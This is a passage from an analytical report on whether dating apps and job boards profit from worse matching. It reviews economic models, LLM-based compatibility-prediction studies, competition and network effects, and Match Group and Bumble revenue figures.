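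The expensive pool gets worse at the same time. Every low type who meets a high type is also a low type whom a high type has to meet. The platform can charge 0.2 more for the cheap pool but has to take 0.8 off the expensive one. In symbols, if π is the share of high types, revenue per user is

$$(1-\pi)W_L + \pi\,[W_H - (W_{HL} - W_L)],$$

where W_L and W_H are what each type's own pool is worth to it and W_HL is what the cheap pool is worth to a high type. Mixing lowers the average of W_L and W_H and raises the rent W_HL − W_L, so revenue falls on both counts.

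Low types can still do badly in this model, because the platform may refuse to serve them. Without a cheap pool for high types to switch to, the platform doesn't have to leave them any rent and can charge them the full 4. In the example, this would bring in 160, which is less than separate pools do. With the same match values, though, excluding low types becomes more profitable once high types make up about half of all users or slightly less. In such cases, the platform in Wittbrodt's model excludes low types and gives everyone it does serve the best available mix of partners.

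### Charging only the unmatched

In Wittbrodt's basic model, users keep paying whether or not they are matched, so the platform has no obvious reason to prolong their search. Assortative matching remains the most profitable even when only unmatched users pay, because the argument about pools still holds under that fee.

A fee that stops at the match gives users an extra reason to accept one, so low types remain willing to match with each other. It adds the same amount to the value of every match a user could make, so the gain from pairing high with high and low with low stays the same. A high type in the cheap pool expects to pay the same fees as a low type there, so the fee doesn't make that pool less attractive to her. Mixing the pools therefore still lowers what people will pay and raises the rent.

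Longer searches mean more payments per user, but people who expect a longer search will pay less for each period of it. Gieselmann's worked example shows this for low types. When the platform charges a fee of 0.5 and arranges refusals, it captures the full value of their search and collects about 0.82 per entrant. If it could charge 1 and match them at once, it would still capture the full value but would collect 0.90, because fewer of them would drop out before matching. Delay earns the platform less than a higher fee would, so the platform uses delay when it can't charge that fee.

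The result is less secure for success fees. A fee charged at the match makes users slower to accept, so Wittbrodt also has to assume that they still accept others of their own type.

### Holding out and slowing down

The argument about pools depends on low types being willing to match with each other. Wittbrodt calls this the no-holdout condition and gives a sufficient test for it,

$$f_{LL} > \frac{2k}{1+k}\,f_{LH},$$

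where f_LL and f_LH are the values of a low-low and a mixed match, and k is larger when meetings are more frequent and users more patient. If the test fails, low types may refuse each other and hold out for a high type. A technology that speeds up search raises k and so makes the test harder to pass.

Low types who refuse each other stay unmatched longer, so high types find more people available. Wittbrodt gives a numerical example in which half the users are high types and a pair of low types produces a fiftieth as much as a mixed pair. If the platform makes nine in ten introductions between different types, it earns 55% more than it would by serving only high types, and more than three times what it would earn with separate pools. Total output is at least 0.9% lower than with separate pools.

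In another of his examples, a low-low match is worth 8% of a mixed one, and mixing raises the market's total output. Output is highest when just over half of all introductions are between different types, at about 4.5% above its level with separate pools. So a platform that departs from assortative matching isn't necessarily harming its users. Both examples depend on low-low matches being nearly worthless compared with mixed ones, which seems unlikely in dating but could happen in a labour market where beginners achieve little without an experienced partner.

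The conclusion also changes when the platform controls how often people meet. It can make introductions less frequent in the cheap pool without affecting the expensive one, which it could not do by changing the mix of partners. If it halves the chance of an introduction in the cheap pool of the one-round example, that pool is worth 0.5 to a low type and 1 to a high type. The high type's rent falls from 1 to 0.5, so the platform can raise the expensive fee from 3 to 3.5. It gains 0.5 from each high type and loses 0.5 from each low type, so the change is profitable only if high types outnumber low types.

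Wittbrodt proves that a platform may slow meetings for low types in markets where the two types would refuse each other. He leaves open what happens if slower meetings make the two types willing to accept each other. Low types in the slowed pool still meet only suitable partners, but they wait longer for them. A dating app that followed this logic would limit how many profiles its free users see in a day without showing them worse profiles.

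### What separates the two models

Once Gieselmann's platform can charge each type freely, it too chooses assortative matching. Wittbrodt's platform doesn't know users' types, but it can come close to charging by type because users sort themselves into pools with different prices. The disagreement therefore doesn't seem to come from the fact that only Gieselmann's platform knows everyone's type.

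In Gieselmann's model, delaying matches is profitable only if a longer search brings in more money and something stops the platform from charging directly for the value of a quick match. In Wittbrodt's basic model, a longer search brings in nothing extra, so a fee ceiling alone would give the platform no reason to delay anyone. When he lets the platform charge only unmatched users, a longer search brings in more payments, but the platform is also free to raise the fee. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* cites Wu and colleagues for the conflict between subscription apps and their users. That conflict depends in the same way on whether the platform can raise its fee.

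Users in both models know the matching rule when they decide whether to pay. If they didn't, the platform would have the same problem as a seller that can shorten a product's life after the sale. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, consumers who can't observe how often the intermediary diverts them expect more diversion, so fewer of them visit.

### A checklist

The first question about a real platform is whether it earns more when people search longer. If it collects only success fees, it lacks the motive for delay in Gieselmann's model. If its income grows with search time, four questions help show which model is the better guide.

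1. Can the platform price by type? The thing to look at is what the expensive tier buys. If it gives access to a different pool of people, as in Wittbrodt's menu, the platform can profit from sorting users well. If it buys only extra features while everyone searches the same pool, the platform is closer to Gieselmann's single fee. The same goes for a job board that charges one price per click for easy and difficult vacancies alike.

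2. Is there a fee ceiling? One test is to compare the dearest plan with what people pay a matchmaker or recruiter for the same result. Human agents also do work that a platform doesn't, so a gap proves little by itself. It is more telling if the platform has improved its matches and failed to make a higher price stick.

3. Does it live on advertising? The share of revenue matters, and so does the number of advertisements per visit. A platform that could show more of them without driving people away has less need to prolong the search. The motive is also weaker where many users soon find a partner or a job by other means.

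4. Do users misjudge their prospects? An analyst can ask new users how long they expect to search and compare their answers with how long they do. Overestimates matter most among people who keep paying and keep approaching others who never reply. The platform can find these users in its own records, and it can then either tell them what their chances are or go on charging them.

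## Separating faster search from better information about fit

In the models by Gieselmann and Wittbrodt, everyone agrees on who is desirable. Real people's tastes also differ, so two equally popular people can be wrong for each other. The model by Antler and colleagues considers only these differences in taste, and in it the platform gains from faster search but loses from better information about fit. AI can improve both, so its effect on revenue depends partly on which it improves more.

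### Tastes on a circle

A simple model places each user's taste at a point on a circle. No user is more desirable than another, and two users suit each other better the closer they are. The platform can tell whether two users are within a distance α₀ of each other, and it introduces only pairs who are. Each user meets such a person at a rate µ. The couple then leave the platform, knowing only that they are within α₀ of each other.

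They learn the rest by being together. After t years they know whether the distance between them is more than α₀e^(−λt). They therefore discover a very bad match early but take much longer to tell a good match from an excellent one.

A partner at distance α is worth 1 − βα a year. Once a couple know their distance, each of them compares staying with going back to the platform, which costs a fee φ. They part if the distance is greater than a cut-off αₛ, where the two are worth the same:

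$$\frac{1-\beta\alpha_s}{r} = W - \phi.$$

Here W is the value of being on the platform and r is the rate at which users discount the future. The share of couples who stay together is γ = αₛ/α₀. Newcomers join free, so the platform earns

$$\phi\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)$$

from each of them on average.

In a worked example, a perfect partner is worth 100 a year and the worst partner who passes the screen is worth 20. Users wait a year on average for an introduction and discount the future at 5% a year, and λ is 1. The model then gives a best fee of 242, which is very high because users have no other way to meet anyone. The platform can improve either by making introductions twice as often or by screening finely enough that the worst partner who passes is worth 40.

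| | Starting point | Introductions twice as often | Finer screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples who part, at the old fee | 38% | 41% | 28% |
| Revenue per newcomer, at the old fee | 150 | 170 | 94 |
| Best fee | 242 | 231 | 183 |
| Revenue per newcomer, at the best fee | 150 | 170 | 98 |
| Value of joining to a newcomer | 1,253 | 1,310 | 1,403 |

Faster introductions make it more attractive to return to the platform, because the next partner arrives sooner, but they don't make couples better suited. At the old fee, the value a partner must provide for a user to stay with them rises from 51 to 53 a year, and more couples fall short of it.

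Finer screening raises that standard further, to 57, because the next partner is also likely to be better. But it also removes the partners worth between 20 and 40, all of whom would have returned to the platform. Antler and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger in their model, so better information about fit shrinks the repeat clientele.

The best fee falls in both cases. Finer screening leaves fewer people with a reason to return, so the platform cuts its fee to win some of them back. Faster introductions make more people want to return, which by itself would support a higher fee, but they also make people more sensitive to the fee. This added sensitivity outweighs the higher demand only if users are patient enough. If they discount the future at 20% a year instead of 5%, doubling the speed of introductions raises the best fee by about 5%.

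Newcomers gain from both improvements. With finer screening they gain about 150 each, roughly three times what the platform loses, so the improvement would be worth making even though this platform would not pay for it.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The result depends heavily on free first entry. If the platform charged the same fee every time someone joined, including the first time, it would set the fee in the example at 1,143, the full average value of a first match. Nobody would pay that twice, so the platform would have no repeat customers to protect. Finer screening would raise the fee to 1,333, so the platform would gain from better information about fit.

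Few daters would pay such a sum in advance, but a smaller joining fee can be enough if it rises with the value of joining. With the return fees in the table, the platform gains from finer screening once it captures about a third of the benefit to newcomers. A fixed joining fee doesn't affect whether the platform gains, unless better matches also attract more newcomers.

The loss from finer screening also depends on couples returning to the same platform after they break up. If only one break-up in ten led back to it, and users otherwise behaved as before, the loss would shrink from 51 per newcomer to about 3, which almost any other benefit would outweigh. The low return rates in YipitData's figures suggest that a single app has only a weak motive to hold back finer screening.

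Antler and colleagues argue that their results carry over to hiring, where an employer and a worker also gradually learn how well they fit. But a large employer returns to a job board whenever it has a vacancy, whether or not the last hire worked out. With such customers, good matches are much less likely to lead to lost business than they are in dating.

Competition can push a platform to adopt finer screening even if it then earns less from each newcomer. Suppose two identical platforms share the newcomers equally and one of them adopts finer screening. If all the newcomers move to it, it earns more than before, because it earns 98 instead of 150 from each but has twice as many. Once the other platform copies it, each has half the newcomers again and earns only 98 from each. Both would have preferred to leave matching as it was, but either would have risked losing its newcomers by doing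 so. A selective platform may also be able to charge more. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) shows that a platform can compete by offering fewer candidates at a higher price than platforms with unrestricted choice.

How a platform charges matters most when search gets faster. As Antler and colleagues note, a monthly subscription works like their fee per search only if the platform raises the monthly price when searches get shorter. In the example, the price would have to rise from about 20 to about 39 a month. A subscription app that can't raise its price this way loses from faster search as well.

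The three economists allow for advertising income and show that their results hold if it is small. If a free app earns money only from advertising, its revenue depends on how long people spend searching over their lifetime. With the numbers above and no fee, doubling the speed of search cuts that time by 35%, even though users part more often. Finer screening cuts it by 14%. Such an app therefore has more reason to avoid faster search than finer screening, though both reduce its revenue.

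### Sorting what AI can improve

In the model, faster search lowers the share of couples who stay together, and better information about fit raises it. To tell which kind of improvement a new AI feature brings, a platform could give it to a random half of its users. After a year, it could check what share of the people who found a partner had come back, and compare the two halves. Both halves would have to pay the same fee, because a higher fee also keeps couples together.

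| What the AI system does | What users get | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or improves profiles | More replies for the same effort | Speed |
| Arranges times and places to meet | Less delay between a match and a date | Speed |
| Ranks candidates by the chance of a mutual like | Fewer refusals | Speed |
| Predicts whether two people will enjoy a first conversation | Fewer wasted dates | Speed |
| Interviews users about what they want from a relationship | Candidates who want the same things | Fit information |
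| Predicts whether a couple will last | Fewer break-ups | Fit information |

The effects of two of these, interviews and profile writing, depend on how they are done. An interview that only establishes that someone wants a non-smoker within ten miles speeds up search, as a filter does. It adds information about fit when it reveals what a couple would otherwise take months to discover, such as how each of them handles money or whether they want children. Profile writing can reduce information about fit if it makes everyone sound equally warm and well travelled.

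Mutual likes are also much easier to predict than lasting fit. An app records millions of likes and refusals, each within days. Data on whether a couple stayed together arrives years later, if ever, and mostly from people who return to the app. Even a platform with no financial preference between faster search and better fit would therefore probably make faster progress on search.

### How well anyone can predict a good match

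*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested how much questionnaires reveal about attraction. Its data came from speed-dating events with 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The students first answered questions on more than a hundred traits and preferences, including personality, values and what they wanted in a partner. Each then had about twelve four-minute dates and rated their desire for each person they met.

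The psychologists split these ratings into three parts: how much someone desired people in general, how much people in general desired them, and how much one person desired another beyond what those two tendencies would predict. The third part was the largest, and it is the one matchmaking services promise to predict. A machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of traits explained 4% to 18% of the first part and 7% to 27% of the second, but it could not predict the third at all.

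The questionnaires partly predicted who would be popular, but not who would suit whom. However, the samples were small, and desire after four minutes is not the same as compatibility. A language model can also use much richer information than a set of ratings.

So far, simulating dates has not helped much with the same kind of data. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) turned the profiles of 552 speed daters into written characters, had language models act out their dates, and asked another model to judge the conversations. They measured how often the predictions ranked a pair that matched above one that didn't; guessing would score 0.50. Using only what was known before the dates, the simulation scored 0.60 and an ordinary statistical model scored 0.61.

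Higher accuracy figures for speed dating can mislead, because most speed dates don't end in a match and a program that always predicted failure could also score highly. *Cognibit* (2026) cites an accuracy of 77.8% for an earlier simulation system, CogniPair, on the same data. A simple statistical model in the same comparison reached 75.3%, but it used ratings people gave after they met. *Cognibit*'s own scoring rule became 3% more accurate when personality similarity was left out, which fits the older finding that comparing traits reveals little.

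The most careful recent test is *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. The researchers set aside the calls between 355 pairs. They then built AI twins of 710 people by instructing a language model to talk like each person, based on that person's other calls. The twins held simulated first conversations for the 355 pairs.

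| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| The twins' simulated conversation | 0.277 |
| A transcript of the real conversation | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from other calls | 0.330 |
| Simulated conversation, questionnaires and ratings, combined by a trained model | 0.378 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The simulations contained information about the particular pair, because substituting another pair's conversation removed the signal. But the same language model did only slightly better when it read the pair's real conversation. Past ratings, which mostly show how generous and how likeable someone is, were more useful than either the simulated or the real conversations. The twins were also poor at judging individuals. For real calls, they correctly identified which person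 liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of cases.

Ye and colleagues had to use a fairly small model that they could run on their own computers, and most people rated their partner close to the top of the scale. A stronger model might find more. But the study looked at how much people liked each other after one call, which they could also find out on a first date. A better model would therefore make their search faster by saving them dates.

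Evidence on whether couples last is more limited. In *RELATE-Sim*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed 101 couples for two years. Language models played the partners in difficult moments, such as a quarrel or a move to another city, and then predicted whether the couple would stay together. They were right for 64.4% of couples, compared with 48.5% when the model saw only descriptions of the partners. With so few couples, the true improvement could be anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. Yue and colleagues also compare the result with a coin toss rather than with always predicting the more common outcome, which might have been right as often.

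These were existing couples, and some of the descriptions came from one partner writing about the other. The same problem affects a second test by Shang and colleagues, on 170 married or divorced couples. Their simulation scored 0.92 and the ordinary statistical model scored a perfect 1.00. But both used answers about trust and conflict within the marriage, which no dating app has before two people meet.

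None of these studies starts with strangers and follows the couples they form for years, so nobody has yet shown that a platform could predict lasting fit from what it knows when it introduces two people. One would therefore expect poor matches even from a platform that is trying its best. If AI makes such predictions reliable and inexpensive and a platform still doesn't use them, the difficulty of predicting fit will become a less convincing explanation for its poor matches.

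### When hiding information helps users

A platform shouldn't necessarily reveal everything it can predict, because users can gain when it hides quality ratings. An example based on the model by Kanoria and Saban shows how large the gain can be. Suppose 50 employers arrive each month, along with 20 top workers and 80 ordinary ones. Everyone's personal liking for a possible match is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a top worker is worth an extra 0.8 to every employer, and looking at a candidate takes almost no effort.

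If employers can see who the top workers are, 28 employers hold out for one. Twenty succeed and 8 leave without hiring anyone. The other employers hire 22 ordinary workers. Holding out is still reasonable for each of the 28, because a top worker they like is worth 1.4 on average, and a 20 in 28 chance of that is worth 1, the same as employers get by considering everyone.

The loss falls on the ordinary workers, who get an average of 0.14 each, counting those who find no job. If only employers may make the first contact, ordinary workers no longer risk rejection when they choose among offers, and their average rises to 0.16. If the platform also hides who the top workers are, employers must look at each candidate to find out. All 50 employers then hire someone, 30 ordinary workers find jobs, and their average rises to 0.23. Employers and top workers do as well as before.

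Kanoria and Saban compare this with Tinder, which gave each profile an attractiveness score but did not show it to users. The speed-dating questionnaires were also best at predicting popularity, so the information a dating app can predict most accurately may be the kind that does the least harm when hidden.

The argument doesn't extend to compatibility. Hiding a rating that everybody agrees on stops too many people from pursuing the same few candidates. Concealing that two particular people would suit each other doesn't reduce this crowding. Kanoria and Saban also assume that the platform wants to maximise users' average welfare, whereas a platform that wants profit might hide ratings for other reasons. Their results don't justify friction in general, because they tested whether a platform could help users by making profiles harder to inspect and found at best a minimal gain.

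## Weighing competition, network size and reputation

A platform that caps match quality risks losing its users to one that doesn't. In Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan's model (*Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, 2018), a monopolist matchmaker may hold back its best technology, and strong competition restores the incentive to improve. Patient users weaken that incentive, and so do network effects, meaning that each user gains from the presence of others.

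Wu and Padmanabhan describe a real case in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* A senior recruiting executive complained to them that his firm's technology worked so well that satisfied clients left faster than the sales team could replace them, so the firm experimented with less effective technology. They don't name the firm or report whether the experiment was profitable. They say they are not accusing matchmakers in general of deliberately providing poor technology.

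### Pricing power and rivals

In this model, when users value the service highly, a monopolist with more pricing power offers worse technology, because a platform that charges more each month loses more when a customer leaves. In Gieselmann's model, by contrast, a platform that can raise its fee far enough has no reason to delay matches.

The two results are compatible if part of the fee has nothing to do with the chance of a match. A small extension of the subscription formula, which is not part of either model, shows how. Suppose a user pays b dollars a month for entertainment, or because she has no other app to turn to, and a further 400h for her monthly chance h of a match worth $400. With g as the share who give up each month, revenue per joiner is

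$$\frac{b+400h}{h+g},$$

which rises with h only if b is less than 400g. When 15% give up each month, the limit is $60. At b = $20, doubling h from 0.05 to 0.10 raises revenue per joiner from $200 to $240. At b = $100, it lowers revenue from $600 to $560. A platform with strong pricing power can therefore charge so much for access that finding someone a partner costs it money.

Rivals push b down, but they also have customers whom an improved platform can win. In the earlier subscription example, a platform that doubled its match rate at a fixed fee needed 25% more joiners to break even. How hard that is depends on its market share. The numbers below assume that all the extra joiners have to come from rivals.

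| Platform's share of all joiners | Share of its rivals' joiners it must win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% |

A small platform gains from better matching even if few people switch to it, while a dominant one gains only if it attracts people who would not otherwise have used any platform.

Patience limits what people will pay for speed. Suppose one app finds a partner in five months and another in ten. Someone who would pay $30 to avoid a month's wait would pay up to $150 more for the faster app, while someone who would pay only $2 a month would pay up to $10 more. Wu and colleagues find that when users are patient, even competing matchmakers choose ineffective technology.

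### How much a self-interested matcher could cost its users

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that maximises the number of users who come back. Each match is worth u to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and she returns with probability q(u). She never returns after a worthless match, because she has given up on the platform, or after a perfect one, because she no longer needs it. The platform therefore does best with mediocre matches. In one example, q(u) = u(1 − u), so 25% of users return after a match worth 0.5 and 9% after a match worth 0.9.

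The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of the total value users get from this platform to the most they could get from any assignment of partners. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-interest never reduces this total. The researchers prove that the ratio is at least 0.18 in the example, so users are guaranteed 18% of the best possible total and may get more. The guarantee is the same for a thousand users as for a million.

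Their laboratory experiment didn't assume any particular q(u). In it, 287 participants recruited online played a game about mining planets. Each planet's payouts varied around an average that was available to the matching algorithm but not to the player. In each of ten rounds, a player could stay on her planet, ask for a new one, or quit and collect 6 cents for every remaining round. One algorithm assigned planets to maximise the players' total earnings. The other learned from players' choices how to maximise requests for a new planet.

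The self-interested algorithm produced at least 50% more requests than the other algorithm, but players earned up to twice as much under the other one. The gap was largest when good planets were scarce. Players would have earned more with random assignment than with the self-interested algorithm, yet they didn't quit significantly more often under it. When good planets were scarce, their average earnings under it were exactly what they would have got by not playing, although the algorithm had no information about how much quitting paid. Many who earned less than 6 cents a round asked for another planet instead of leaving.

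The algorithm served people badly without driving them away, which is evidence against relying on dissatisfied users to discipline a platform. But planets in the experiment couldn't reject players, ten rounds left little time for a bad reputation to spread, and the algorithm had access to the value of every match, which no dating app has.

The game had no second matcher, so the researchers' result on competition comes from a formula and a simulation. They assume a user who wants another match returns to the same platform with probability u, the value of her last match there, and otherwise joins a rival. In each later period she returns from the rival with probability ε, so a small ε means a lost user is hard to win back. With q(u) = u(1 − u), their formula gives these results.

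| Chance of winning back a lost user, per period (ε) | Most profitable match value (u) | Share of periods in which the platform is matching the user |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 5% |

As ε approaches zero, the most profitable match approaches a perfect one. A rival has little effect if users stay with it for only a month or two, but a large effect if it keeps them. Competition also shrinks the business in this model, because the platform matches each user much less often.

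The result depends on users noticing how good their matches are and using one site at a time. In the model, the quality of the rival's matches also has no effect on how many users stay there, so the model can't show what happens if both platforms offer mediocre matches.

### When fewer candidates help

Halaburda and colleagues explain why some users would pay for an app that shows only a handful of profiles a day, even though the limit may look like a way to ration matches. More candidates give a user a better chance of finding someone she likes, but each candidate also has more people to choose from and is less likely to choose her. Which effect is stronger depends on how she feels about staying single.

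In the model, everyone meets the same number of candidates and makes at most one offer, and a couple forms only if two people choose each other. Suppose a candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The table shows the average gain over staying single for two groups, each on its own platform.

| Candidates each person meets | Being single is worth 0 | Being single is worth 80 |
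|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 |

People in the first group accept anyone, so they all match when each has one candidate. When each has five, a person's favourite is worth 83 on average but chooses someone else four times in five. People in the second group reject most candidates anyway, so they gain from having more candidates, up to about seven each.

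A restricted platform can therefore survive beside an unrestricted one and charge more. The higher price helps its users, because it keeps out people who are content to be single and would probably turn them down. Halaburda and colleagues report that eHarmony, which limited the profiles its customers could see, charged 25% more on average than Match.com, which didn't limit them. They see the same pattern when headhunters compete with large job boards, and when estate agents who show clients a few homes compete with sites such as Zillow.

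The restricted platform in the model has no special ability to predict who suits whom, so a high price for a short list of candidates doesn't prove that a platform has a better algorithm. Nor can we conclude from a short list alone that the platform is capping choice. According to Fortune, some of the largest dating apps now plan to show fewer profiles and get people offline sooner. It matters whether such a limit applies to everyone, because the benefit in the model comes from candidates having fewer options too. If subscribers can pay to remove the limit, free users face candidates who still have a wide choice, and the limit looks more like Wittbrodt's slowed-down cheap pool.

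### Why a large pool can work against good matching

Each couple that leaves removes two candidates from the pool. If 10,000 people join the subscription app each month, it has 50,000 users at the original match rate and 40,000 after the rate doubles. When users value a large pool, the platform has another reason to keep people, and Wu and colleagues find that this typically leads to less precise matching. But users also benefit from the larger pool, so the harm to them is smaller than the delay alone would suggest.

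Network size also protects an established platform from better newcomers, including new AI matchmakers. If one person in 500 would suit a particular user, an app with 5,000 members near her has about ten such people. A newcomer with 300 members nearby probably has none, and no algorithm can match her with someone who hasn't joined.

But a platform can lose users faster and still earn more if the same change attracts enough new ones. *Assessing and Quantifying Local Network Effects in an Online Dating Market* studies 120 cities after a dating platform bought a batch of heterosexual users from outside, using the platform's homosexual users, whose pool hadn't changed, as a comparison. Both joining and leaving increased among heterosexual men and women, but joining increased more, and short-term revenue grew by 22%. The study measured the effect of a larger pool, not better matching, and people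 may have left for reasons other than finding a partner.

### Whether reputation solves the problem

*Examining the Theory That Dating Apps Have Incentives to Perform Poorly* summarises an essay arguing that the theory's logic would also apply to many other businesses, though the essay doesn't call the theory wrong. According to the summary, the theory leaves out competition and network effects, which give apps strong reasons to produce successful matches and so attract more users.

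Commenters in the discussion thread *Make product worse, get money* (2025) reply to a similar argument that compares dating apps with pizzerias. They point out that a pizzeria saves money by using worse ingredients, whereas a dating app keeps customers by making worse matches, and that someone who enjoyed a pizza will be hungry again next week. Another commenter doubts that apps withhold better matches, arguing that professional matchmakers and speed-dating events do no better.

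The argument from reputation has two parts: people who fail also leave, and couples recruit their friends. The first is already in the subscription formula as g. Disappointed users may do further damage by warning others off. If every five of them put off one person who would have joined, revenue per potential joiner becomes

$$\frac{p}{1.2g+h}$$

before counting any returns or recommendations. When the match rate doubles, the platform now breaks even if the share giving up each month falls from 15% to 10.8%. Without the warnings, it would have to fall to 10%. Complaints therefore help, but not much, and the ranking experiment at Wantedly Visit suggested a fall only to about 14.4%.

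Recommendations could make a larger difference, but people have to know which app to recommend. A commenter in *Make product worse, get money* notes that daters stop trying apps after their first success, so everyone still looking has experienced only failures. The same commenter recalls that eHarmony once advertised a better record of turning matches into marriages, a claim that proved misleading.

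Friends can pool what they know about dating apps. Suppose twenty friends use an app with a 5% monthly chance of a match, another twenty use one with a 10% chance, and all keep searching for six months. On average, five people in the first group and nine in the second will find someone. But about one time in nine, the better app will produce no more matches than the worse one. With two hundred people on each app the difference would be clear, but few people know that many daters well enough to know how their searches went.

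An app can also earn a bad reputation for reasons unrelated to its matching rule. Michigan Public (2024) compares dating apps with the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Daters who want a lasting relationship can't tell from a profile who else wants one. If some of them leave in frustration, those who stay have an even harder time finding each other.

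### How much competition dating apps face

Match Group owns dozens of apps besides Tinder and Hinge, and Tech Policy Press puts its share of the market at roughly two-thirds. If its share of joiners is similar, doubling the match rate across all its apps at fixed fees would pay only if the company won half of its rivals' joiners or brought in many people who use no app. Improving Tinder alone might win customers more easily, but some would come from Hinge. Much of this concentration came from takeovers. The company bought 25 rival dating apps in a decade, according to *Antitrust and Commitment Issues* (Gilbert, 2019).

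Concentration has the opposite effect through reputation, because a larger company has more to gain or lose from how people regard online dating as a whole. When a couple tells friends to try online dating without naming an app, a company with two-thirds of the market can expect about two-thirds of the resulting customers, and a small app gets almost none. The largest company also loses the most when people tire of dating apps. Fortune reports that downloads have fallen for six years in a row and that the industry's revenue fell last year for the first time, to about $6.07 billion.

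Many people use more than one dating app. Earnest Analytics' *Bumble adding Tinder customers in dating app market* found from credit-card data that 30% of Tinder's customers also used Bumble, an independent competitor, in June 2023, up from 25% a year earlier. Only a little over 5% used Tinder's sister apps, Hinge or Match.com. *Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option* (2025) also states that daters typically use several apps, citing a survey of which ones they had ever used. Such lifetime figures are less useful here because they would include people who tried the apps one after another.

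When people use two apps at once, an app loses less revenue by improving its matching, but it also gains less. Suppose a user pays $20 a month to each of two apps. Every month, she has a 5% chance of finding a match on each app and a 15% chance of giving up. She stays for four months on average and pays each app $80. If one app doubles its match rate, both receive about $67. The improved app loses 17% of its revenue from her, compared with 20% if she used only that app, because the other app might have matched her anyway. If the other app already had a 30% monthly chance of matching her, the loss would be only 9%. But the improved app can't win her as a new customer, because she already pays for it, and its competitor loses the same amount.

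Fake profiles make an app look busier than it is. Gieselmann and Rasch (2021), in *Platform Investment Incentives*, find that competition protects users from them when each user joins only one platform. When users on one side of the market join several, fake profiles can raise both demand and profits.

Two dating apps can share users without being substitutes, since people may use one for casual dates and the other to look for a spouse. The usual test is whether customers switch after a price rise, which doesn't work for a free app. *Final report for the project "Defining what the relevant market is"* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, 2025) covers a project, described by the German research funder DFG, to develop a survey method that doesn't rely on price changes. If such a survey found that few Tinder users would move to Bumble when Tinder got worse, each app would be close to a monopolist over its own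 users, however many apps they had installed.

The alternative to a dating app may also be using no app, but that has become less attractive for people whose friends no longer introduce them to anyone. According to *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026), meeting online had overtaken meeting through friends as the most common way for couples to meet by 2013. Competition protects users even less reliably in hiring, where it can increase steering, the practice of directing users toward options that pay the platform more.

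### What to check for a given platform

To learn what substitutes a platform has, an analyst can ask new users where they would have gone if it had been closed, with "nowhere" as a possible answer. A field test is more informative. The platform improves matching in some cities but not others, then compares how many people join in each group.

The relevant measure of how much people use several platforms is the number who pay for or actively use two in the same month. What they do when they leave is also useful to know, because someone who drops only one app has probably judged it worse than the others.

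If a platform's size is stable, faster matching costs the platform nothing when the share of joiners who either return after a match or come because a matched user recommended it equals the share of leavers who have found a match. At the starting point of the subscription example, a quarter of leavers are matched, so a quarter of joiners would have to arrive in one of these ways.

A published success rate is useful only if it covers everyone who joined in a given month, including those who soon quit, follows them for a fixed time, and can be checked by someone outside the company. A dating app that attracts people who want to marry will report more marriages even if its matching is no better, so apps should be compared using users who joined with the same aim.

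## Dating apps: looking for evidence that match quality is held down

Match Group took in $853 million in the second quarter of 2026, and only $13 million of it, about 1.5%, was indirect revenue, which comes mainly from advertisers, according to its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). The rest came from users who bought subscriptions or one-off extras. Gieselmann's result about platforms that prolong search to show more advertisements therefore has little bearing on Match Group. Her result about fees that cannot rise to the value of a match may still apply.

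The table combines second-quarter figures for Match Group's apps with third-quarter figures for Match Group and Bumble from two StockStory articles, *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) and *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026). Changes are from a year earlier.

| | Revenue | Paying users | Monthly revenue per paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Group, third quarter | $891.2 million (−2.5%) | 13.8 million (−5%) | $21.19 (+3%) |
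| Bumble, third quarter | $207.1 million (−15.9%) | 3.08 million (−14%) | $22.14 (−2.2%) |
| Tinder, second quarter | $457 million (−1%) | 8.5 million (−5%) | $17.90 (+4%) |
| Hinge, second quarter | $204 million (+22%) | 2.0 million (+17%) | $33.11 (+4%) |
| Match Group's other apps, second quarter | $179 million (−17%) | 2.7 million (−21%) | $22.24 (+4%) |

Match Group is still offsetting part of its loss of paying users by earning more from each one, but Bumble's revenue per paying user has started to fall too. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that an investment firm is taking Bumble private, so outsiders will probably learn less about its finances.

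Hinge's revenue is growing even though it promises users that it is "designed to be deleted". Some of the growth comes from entering new countries, with revenue in its newer European markets up 86%. But revenue also grew by more than 10% in its older markets, where the number of monthly users hardly changed. Hinge also earns 85% more per paying user than Tinder. These figures don't prove that its matches are better, because people who want a lasting relationship may be willing to pay more anyway.

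Hinge now also lets people who come back after deleting their accounts restore their old profile details instead of starting again. This raises the return rate in the subscription formula without making any match worse.

### What would count as evidence

Disappointing matches alone don't show that an app is limiting match quality. Stronger evidence would be that an app tested a better matching method and dropped it because it lost money. Other evidence would be a ranking that gives weight to revenue, so that a more profitable introduction can rank above a better one, or information that would help people find each other but that the app shows only to paying users.

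An abandoned test would come closest to proving intent, but companies have little reason to announce one. Paywalls are easy to see but prove less, because every business with a free version withholds something from it.

### Better methods that the apps have tested

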